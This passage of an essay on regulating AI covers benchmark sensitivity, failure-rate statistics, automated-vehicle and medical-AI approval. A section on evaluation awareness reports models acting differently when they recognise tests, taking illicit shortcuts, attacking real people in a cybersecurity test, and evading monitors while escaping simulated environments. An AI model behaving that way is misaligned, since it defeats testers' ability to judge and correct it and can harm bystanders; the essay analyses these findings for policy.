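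The averages hid many changes from safe to unsafe answers and from unsafe to safe. Between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.9% of the requests unsafely in the standard wording, but 27.8% in at least one of the five wordings. The second figure matters more for deliberate misuse, because someone who gets a safe answer can ask again in different words. Testers can also try several wordings. On average, a single wording exposed about 53% of the requests that got an unsafe answer in any of the five, and three wordings exposed about 85%.

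### When a model recognises the test

A car behaves differently in a laboratory only if its maker programs it to, as Volkswagen did, but frontier models now often recognise that they may be in a test without anyone having programmed them to look for one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

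These findings measure how often the possibility came up, but it is harder to establish whether it changes what a model does, and the evidence conflicts. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models working on long tasks at OpenAI handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its score substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective, so some of them may have failed partly because they misunderstood the test.

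The opposite happened with Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post that peralice (2026) calls very tentative, describes a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The results may be easier to reconcile than they look, because the added line identified the task as part of a benchmark and also indicated roughly what the benchmark measured.

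A regulator could correct for tests that always made models look 10% safer than they are, but not for an error that varies in size and direction from one model to the next. Developers publish little that would help. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another forum post, reports Anthropic's finding that recognizing a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

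*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A developer might argue that such behaviour should not count if the model took the people in the test for fictional ones. AISI had to consider this question after a cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. When the researchers replayed the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A regulator who followed the paper's advice would have firmer grounds for blocking a model that fails than for approving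 one that passes.

Testing a narrow product can avoid much of this problem. A regulator can test a CV sorter on last month's real CVs, in the same format and through the same software, so that nothing distinguishes the test from normal use. Evaluators can't do the same when testing whether a model would help with a biological attack, because they can't use a real attack.

### What a clean run of trials proves

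Testers can use statistics to put an upper limit on a system's failure rate without knowing why it fails, provided that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, because nobody knows which variables affect a model's answers, there is no reliable way to put a limit on the risk from a model that has passed a benchmark.

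Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the limit, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

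After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*, in the sense that a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a run. This limit is about 3% after 100 clean trials and about 0.6% after 500. Even if the system made no errors in 500 trials, a hospital that used it on 10,000 scans a year could still get up to 60 wrong readings a year.

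Showing that a failure is rare takes a very long test. To show that a talking toy gives a dangerous instruction in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, its maker would need to run about 30,000 conversations in which the toy never gives one. A limit of one failure in a million requires three million trials without a failure, and automated vehicles need an enormous number of test miles for the same reason.

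The calculation is valid only if the maker reports every attempt. A system that fails 3% of the time has about a 4.8% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If its maker runs the whole test 20 times with fresh cases, the chance that at least one run has no failures rises to 62%. A law that accepts a failure-free run as proof should require makers to register each test before they start it.

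The trials also have to be independent, and rewordings of one request are not. In the experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues, each model gave 3,200 responses to 160 requests, each worded 20 ways. If a model had refused every time, treating the responses as independent would have put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.09%. But if all 20 wordings of a request always produced the same result, the model would have passed only 160 trials, and the limit would be 1.9%.

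Above all, later use has to resemble the trials. For example, Zhou and colleagues checked for random variation by putting the standard wording of all 370 requests to two models five times. No request went from a safe answer to an unsafe one, so by the 3/*n* rule, such changes should affect fewer than 0.8% of requests. But with the other four wordings, 6.2% of the requests to one model and 9.2% of those to the other changed from safe to unsafe. The 0.8% limit applied only to repeats of the same wording.

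The main statistical argument for rules about narrow uses is that testers can draw a random sample of real cases. A hospital that wants to test a scan reader can list the scans it made last year, draw 500 at random and have specialists check the readings. It knows which machines and patients the result covers, and that it has to test again if it buys a new scanner. The developer of a general-purpose model has no list of future requests to draw from. Even in a narrow use, random sampling is not enough to test for attacks, because attackers search for inputs that make the system fail. A sample of last month's job applications may not show how a model handles a CV with hidden instructions, so a regulator needs a separate test for attacks.

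### Rules by application, with people watching

Stanovsky and colleagues would stop relying on benchmarks and have regulators sort applications into two tiers. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and legal decisions, would need human oversight and audits of what the system produces in use. Lower-risk applications, such as summarising, image generation and content recommendation, would need warnings and disclaimers, as some hazardous household substances do.

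The tiers need finer distinctions than these examples suggest. A program that summarises doctors' notes is a summarising tool, but an error in its summary could lead to the wrong treatment. The proposal is also poorly suited to the harms in the experiment. Experts cannot review every conversation with a public chatbot, and a disclaimer will not deter someone who wants to smuggle cocaine.

Human oversight has limits in high-risk applications too. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that the person in charge can end up approving outputs without checking them, and they want research on interfaces that keep experts engaged. Someone who approves 500 correct readings in a row may well stop looking closely before the first wrong one. Companies often use another AI model to monitor agents, and this is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,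 found that many properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest of AISI's simulated test environments, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to break out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

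The main objection to the proposal is that narrow systems also fail outside their test data. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves describe how models succeed on a benchmark by learning shortcuts. A model that reads medical scans might, for instance, learn to recognise the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients rather than the disease itself. Their examples of real harm, biased risk scores in criminal justice and racial disparities in a healthcare algorithm, also come from narrow systems. Writing rules by application would not have made either system reliable.

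Defining a product's use makes its failures easier to look for, because an auditor knows what counts as an error and can keep drawing new samples after the product goes on sale. If a program that reads scans passed its original test by relying on a shortcut, new samples can reveal this when the hospital changes its scanners. Sampling works best where the correct answer becomes known later, as it often does when a patient has further tests. An employer seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, so even regular samples of a CV sorter's decisions will miss many of its mistakes. Bias audits avoid part of this difficulty by comparing how often the program selects people from different groups.

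## Setting a safety level for automated vehicles

A driverless car's mistakes are easier to count than those of software that sorts CVs, because crashes cause visible damage, and police and insurers already record the crashes of human drivers. A measurable safety limit should therefore be easier to write for cars than for almost any other use of AI. Yet the main laws on automated driving start from a broad safety goal, such as freedom from "unreasonable risk". To make that goal checkable, lawmakers compare the car with a human driver, so they must decide which kind of driver to use.

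### Which human driver?

The law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland consulted on three possible safety levels for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

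The average human crash rate is a low standard because it includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. Suppose ten drivers each cover the same distance. Nine of them have one crash per million miles, and the tenth, who drinks, has eleven. The average is two, so a car that only matched it would crash twice as often as each sober driver.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act allows a stricter standard, but the Department for Transport proposes to require only equivalence with these drivers. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a British one would depart from international rules and delay the benefits of automated vehicles.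 Some respondents thought the proposal unambitious because machines don't get tired.

EU law makes a similar comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. That standard sounds closer to the average driver, although a driverless taxi would presumably be compared with a taxi driven by a professional. Manufacturers must also consider any available data on careful drivers when they set their own targets. The new United Nations (UN) rules combine the two ideas by requiring a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

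The careful driver is a better target than the average one but harder to measure, because crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest. The Department's ten draft principles therefore describe how such a person drives, for example by obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to the emergency services. British driving examiners have helped adapt their own assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method, which would use as its model a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

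The Department makes the doubtful assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. An examiner who watches a person drive for an hour can assume a great deal, such as that the person knows what a pedestrian is and would notice hitting one. A machine could drive perfectly for an hour and still lack some ability that the examiner never thought to test.

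### What a manufacturer must submit

The EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles that run in a predefined area, travel a fixed route or park themselves. The manufacturer applies to a national authority for type approval, which is permission to sell vehicles of that design. It must first describe the operational design domain, the conditions the system is built for, such as driving on certain streets in daylight without fog. It then submits its safety targets, its analysis of what could go wrong, its test results and their uncertainty, and a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

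Some requirements are very precise. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, it must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least:

*v* / 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is the difference between the two speeds, and *β* is the hardest braking the regulation assumes, 6 metres per second squared for a car with belted passengers. The formula allows *ρ* = 0.1 seconds for the car to react and *τ* = 0.3 seconds for it to reach full braking. If the car is travelling 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) faster than the other vehicle, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. A shuttle with standing passengers cannot brake as hard without throwing them over,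 so its threshold at the same speed difference is 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres. An inspector can test either vehicle against its threshold on a track.

No list of such scenarios is complete, so the manufacturer has to identify other foreseeable dangers in the vehicle's operating conditions, including equipment failures, and the authority checks the manufacturer's reasoning. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards and watching for new ones once the vehicles are on the road. If the manufacturer relies on simulations, it has to show that they are credible. Approval means that the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

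The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's own argument. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the rules' approach as "safety assurance" rather than a set of stated performance metrics. The manufacturer must submit a safety case. It might claim that its car can handle children running out from between parked vehicles, argue that the car slows wherever its view is blocked, and support this with simulations, track tests and road data. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance.

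The manufacturer also has to explain how it defines a competent and careful driver. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows it to use crash data, a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, and doesn't presume that any of these is better than the others. This flexibility makes sense while methods are developing, but two manufacturers could meet the same safety level using different definitions that they chose themselves. Approval authorities will have to make sure these definitions don't gradually shift towards whatever each car does well.

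### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Countries adopted two matching UN texts on 24 June 2026, according to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. China, Japan, European countries and the United States all voted in favour. One text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The other text is a global technical regulation, which each country must put into effect through its own law. The United States takes part only in this second arrangement.

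| | Safety level | Check before public use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Free of unreasonable risk, and at least a competent and careful driver | Approval authority assesses the safety case and audits the company | Objection period still running |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more risk than comparable manual driving | Approval authority assesses documents, runs tests and audits the company | In force |
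| Great Britain | At least a careful and competent driver | Type approval, then authorisation by the government | Act passed, safety principles in draft |
| United States (federal) | No level specific to automated driving | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Performance standard in preparation |

The British consultation was open until 9 September 2026, and the government planned to put the principles to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full framework is expected by late 2027.

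The United States has detailed federal standards for vehicles, but regulators wrote many of them decades ago for cars with human drivers. Much of NHTSA's recent work removes requirements that make no sense without a human driver, such as windscreen wipers on a car with no manual controls. A company needs an exemption to sell a vehicle that doesn't meet a standard, and NHTSA now attaches operating conditions to these exemptions that it can change as the system develops. A company that fits an automated system to an otherwise ordinary car doesn't need an exemption.

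NHTSA began work in March 2026 on performance requirements for how automated vehicles drive. By law these must be objective, so a requirement to "drive like a careful person" will not be enough. Until the requirements exist, the agency mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Companies have to report certain crashes, and NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up of crash reports, which also cover driver assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

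### How many miles would prove it

The most direct way to prove that automated vehicles are safe would be to drive them and count the deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculates how long this would take. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, a company's cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (three divided by that rate) for the company to be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

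Cars twice as safe as the average human driver would usually fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. Over that distance, cars exactly as safe as the human average would be expected to have three deaths. Cars twice as safe would be expected to have 1.5, and their chance of having none is *e*^(−1.5), or about 22%. A law that required zero deaths would therefore reject nearly four out of five fleets that would halve the number of deaths. Cars ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

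A regulator could accept some deaths and estimate the death rate instead, but that takes longer. To know the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, the company would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

The EU regulation's one overall number has the same difficulty. A footnote suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation could be an acceptable level for putting a system on the market, though a manufacturer may use other metrics. At 25 miles per hour, this is one death in 250 million miles. Showing that a system meets this level through road driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars. The number is useful as a target for engineering calculations, but authorities cannot wait for road driving to confirm that a new system meets it.

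Common harms are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety for deaths and injuries, because real cars will have some failures. They called for new methods and for rules that evolve with the technology.

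Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. It passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At the American average, human drivers would have had about two deaths over that distance, which is still too few for a firm comparison. Waymo also drove these miles after regulators had let it onto the roads, and it kept changing its software during that time. Regulators can use mileage to confirm or reverse their approval of a car, but they have to base the first decision on other evidence.

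### What the crash data show

The most detailed peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks. The Department for Transport, citing this work, puts the reduction in crashes with serious injuries at 85%. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92%, and crashes that injured cyclists and those that injured motorcyclists each fell by 82%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most of eleven groups of crash types.

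The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published a newer study in July. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Carrier Management (2026) reports that in about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

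Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Waymo had 64 crashes, but would have had about 203 at the human rate. By Kalra and Paddock's approximation, a count of 64 is consistent with an underlying figure between 48 and 80, far below 203.

The benchmark is a greater source of doubt. Waymo has to report even minor bumps, while human drivers often don't report theirs. To make the two comparable, the IIHS researchers read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They kept only about a fifth of the reports across all companies. A stricter reader would have kept more, but would have had to count 139 more Waymo crashes to close the gap with human drivers. Comparing insurance claims avoids this judgement and also favours Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims against Waymo were 92% lower than for human drivers in general,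 and 90% lower than for drivers of new cars with modern safety aids.

However, these comparisons are with ordinary drivers, including drunk ones. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) criticizes that standard in its headline. Whether Waymo also meets the British level depends on how much safer careful drivers are than average. With a 68% reduction, Waymo beats careful drivers unless they crash less than about a third as often as the average driver. That seems unlikely, because Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal American crashes, and removing all of those would still leave more than half.

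The reduction was smaller in some cities. It was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. In San Francisco, a careful driver would match Waymo by crashing about a third less often than average. None of the four cities has snowy winters or left-hand traffic, so the British government could not adopt the result as it stands. Its draft principles require comparisons with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places.

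The evidence on crash rates also covers only Waymo, because no other operator's mileage was available to IIHS. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but without mileage it can compare the types of crash but not how often they happen. IIHS wants the federal reporting system improved. A regulator that intends to hold companies to a human crash rate should at least require each to report how far its cars have driven.

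### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

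Pulling over is normally safe. The EU regulation now requires a vehicle that has had an accident to aim to stop and reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable state in which a further crash is less likely. Cruise's engineers had programmed a similar response, and it caused some of the worst harm. A manufacturer could pass the EU's pedestrian and cut-in tests without anyone checking whether its car can detect a person underneath it.

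Crash statistics would not have settled the matter either, because they would have recorded one more injury collision set off by another driver. Comparing the vehicle with a careful human driver is much more useful here. Such a driver might have been unable to avoid hitting the woman, but would have stayed where they were and got out to look. This comparison can therefore be applied to a single event, long before there are enough miles to calculate a crash rate.

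California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It declared the vehicles unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying the company had at first not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this account, but within days it stopped driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

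The reporting rules mattered as much as the permits. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing permission to operate was a much heavier penalty.

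California's Department of Motor Vehicles enforced a broad safety goal against Cruise without having to prove that the company's cars crashed more often than human drivers do. The state had no specific rule about pedestrians under vehicles. The department could still act because the harm was plain, anyone could say what a decent driver would have done, and it could withdraw a permit that Cruise needed.

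NHTSA generally doesn't approve cars before they go on the road, so it has to investigate unsafe ones and seek a recall. If a company needs an exemption, however, the agency can restrict it. European and British authorities decide whether to approve the cars before they carry passengers, and can act again afterwards. The British Act also provides for independent investigations and a yearly government report on how the whole fleet performs, which could reveal a steady rise in minor injuries that no single crash would show.

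## Approving medical AI for a stated use

The maker of a medical device has to state its intended purpose, much as the manufacturer of an automated car has to describe the roads and weather the car can handle. The statement covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who will use it. Regulators judge the device against that statement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which calls it the intended use, also relies on it to decide whether the patients in a study were varied enough, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*.

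Suppose a program looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It finds 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of the scans without one. If 100 out of 1,000 emergency patients have a bleed, the program finds 90 of them, misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms, so half of its alarms are right. Among 1,000 outpatients with headaches, perhaps only 10 have a bleed. The program then finds 9 and raises 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve is right. A regulator could reasonably approve the same program for the first group and refuse it for the second.

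How many misses are tolerable depends on what the program replaces. If it only moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue, a radiologist still reads all 1,000, and a miss means the patient waits longer. If it replaces a radiologist who would have found 95 of the 100 bleeds, five more patients go home with an undetected bleed. A regulator can weigh these errors against the benefit if it knows the use, the patient group and the alternative, but not from a claim of 90% accuracy alone.

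### Clearance by comparison

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) describes the three main routes to market under American law. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. New kinds of device with low to moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category for them. Everything else uses the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale.

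Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the FDA go through the 510(k) route. Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of these devices up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo and 21 were premarket approvals. The number of authorisations per year rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of all the authorisations were in radiology. Some entries are new versions of older products, and counting each product once leaves 1,195 products.

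A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety. Relying on this comparison saves a lot of repeated work. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created categories that makers later used to get 181 clearances by comparison.

The drawback is that a device can inherit its predicate's lack of evidence. Alshahrani cites research that traced many AI devices through a chain of predicates to products with no AI in them. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it. Small losses could also add up. If reviewers accepted each new scan reader as equivalent when it found one percentage point fewer bleeds than its predicate, the detection rate would fall from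 90% to 85% over five generations.

Software also changes after clearance, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, lets a maker get some changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what their effects could be. The maker of the scan reader might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and promise to release the new version only if it still finds 90% of bleeds on a fresh set of scans. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission. The changes have to stay within the intended use, so the maker could not use a plan to extend the scan reader from adults to children. A device built on another company's general-purpose model fits this system less well, because that company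 may change the model on its own schedule.

After a device goes on sale, its maker has to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. This works poorly for errors that nobody notices, such as a missed finding on a scan. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for reports on 903 AI devices. They found none for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that makers had recalled. They matched reports by device and maker name, so they may have missed some. Still, a regulator that waits for reports will probably learn of many problems late.

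### How much testing, and how many recalls

Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's published documents on the same 903 devices, authorised up to August 2024. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 55.9% of them and stated that there was none for 24.1%. The documents did not show whether the rest had one. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 41 had a prospective one, which follows patients forward in time, and 12 had a randomised trial. Most of the others were tested on existing data or had no reported study design. Fewer than a third of the studies reported results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age, so a hospital often could not tell whether a device had been tested on patients like its own.

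Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered clinical trials of the devices authorised up to December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to trials, and only three had a trial that mainly measured something patients would care about directly, such as survival or serious illness. They blame this partly on the 510(k) route and partly on insurers who pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit.

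The figure of three needs careful interpretation. A test on stored scans can show well enough whether a program finds bleeds, and a mortality trial would be excessive for software that removes noise from an image. Abulibdeh and colleagues also accept that missing publications don't prove poor oversight, since the FDA sees material that the public doesn't. But finding more bleeds helps patients only if doctors act on the result and treatment works, and a test on stored scans can't show either. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hospitals used to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

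*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. Of the 950 devices studied, 60 (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Overall, 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

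Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer study. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But much of this gap may come from differences between kinds of device. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were purely software. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely.

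The recall studies are therefore weak evidence that a clinical study would prevent recalls. A low recall rate also does not show that the devices work, because a program that misses a few more tumours than it should may never attract a complaint. Clinical studies measure such errors directly, which is a better reason to require them.

### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or above. It is in IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health or lead to an operation, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to check devices. The maker can then put the CE mark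 on the device and sell it across the EU.

The maker must produce a clinical evaluation showing that the benefits of using the device for its intended purpose outweigh the risks. It can rely on data about an equivalent device if it shows that the two are alike technically, biologically and clinically. After sale, it must keep collecting data and report serious incidents. Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works for AI. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no public list of AI-enabled devices like the FDA's, so nobody can repeat the American counts there.

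The AI Act treats most diagnostic AI as high-risk because software in class IIa and above needs an outside check. Medical devices, unlike machinery, remain directly under the Act, so from August 2028 a notified body will check things such as training data, logs and human oversight along with the device's clinical evidence. The Commission can lift requirements that device law already covers. Risk management looks like a candidate because both laws require it, but device law covers training data in much less detail. The AI Act also has its own version of advance approval for changes. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment.

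### What Utah's acne pilot can detect

In October 2026, Utah began letting an app from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, for $4.99 a month and with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients answer questions about their health and scan their faces. The app then rates the acne and chooses from a short list of treatments that physicians approved beforehand. The list includes only treatments applied to the skin (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). The app sends severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

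For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, the app has to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. The company describes the final stage slightly differently, as a monthly check of 10% of prescriptions (Lund 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*).

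The agreement target can catch a poor system. If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, physicians must agree with at least 95 of the prescriptions for the app to pass. An app with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing. But a borderline app, with a true rate of exactly 95%, would fail about 38% of the time. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

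Serious harm is much harder to detect, because it should be rare. By the zero-failure bound, 100 patients without a serious event put its rate below about 3%, and 500 put it below about 0.6%. The table gives the chance that the pilot would see no serious events at all, for several true rates:

| True rate of serious events | No event in 100 patients | No event in 500 patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
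| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

By the 500th patient, the state would almost certainly have noticed a danger that affected one patient in 100, but would more likely than not have missed one that affected one in 1,000. If 100,000 people later used the app, the rarer danger would mean 100 serious events.

The final stage is best at finding faults that suddenly become common, for example after a software update. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 50. A fault that spoils 2% of prescriptions has a 64% chance of turning up in the first week's sample and a 95% chance within three weeks. A fault that spoils one in 1,000 would take about 20 weeks on average to appear in a sample. Physicians also review every case with a side effect, which helps them find harms that patients notice and report.

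These figures are reliable only if the reviewing physician can recognise an error. But the physician may see only the same photographs and answers as the app, so both could miss a condition that an examination in person would reveal. Agreement between them also doesn't show whether the acne gets better. In Utah's earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. About three months after it started, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but likewise had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

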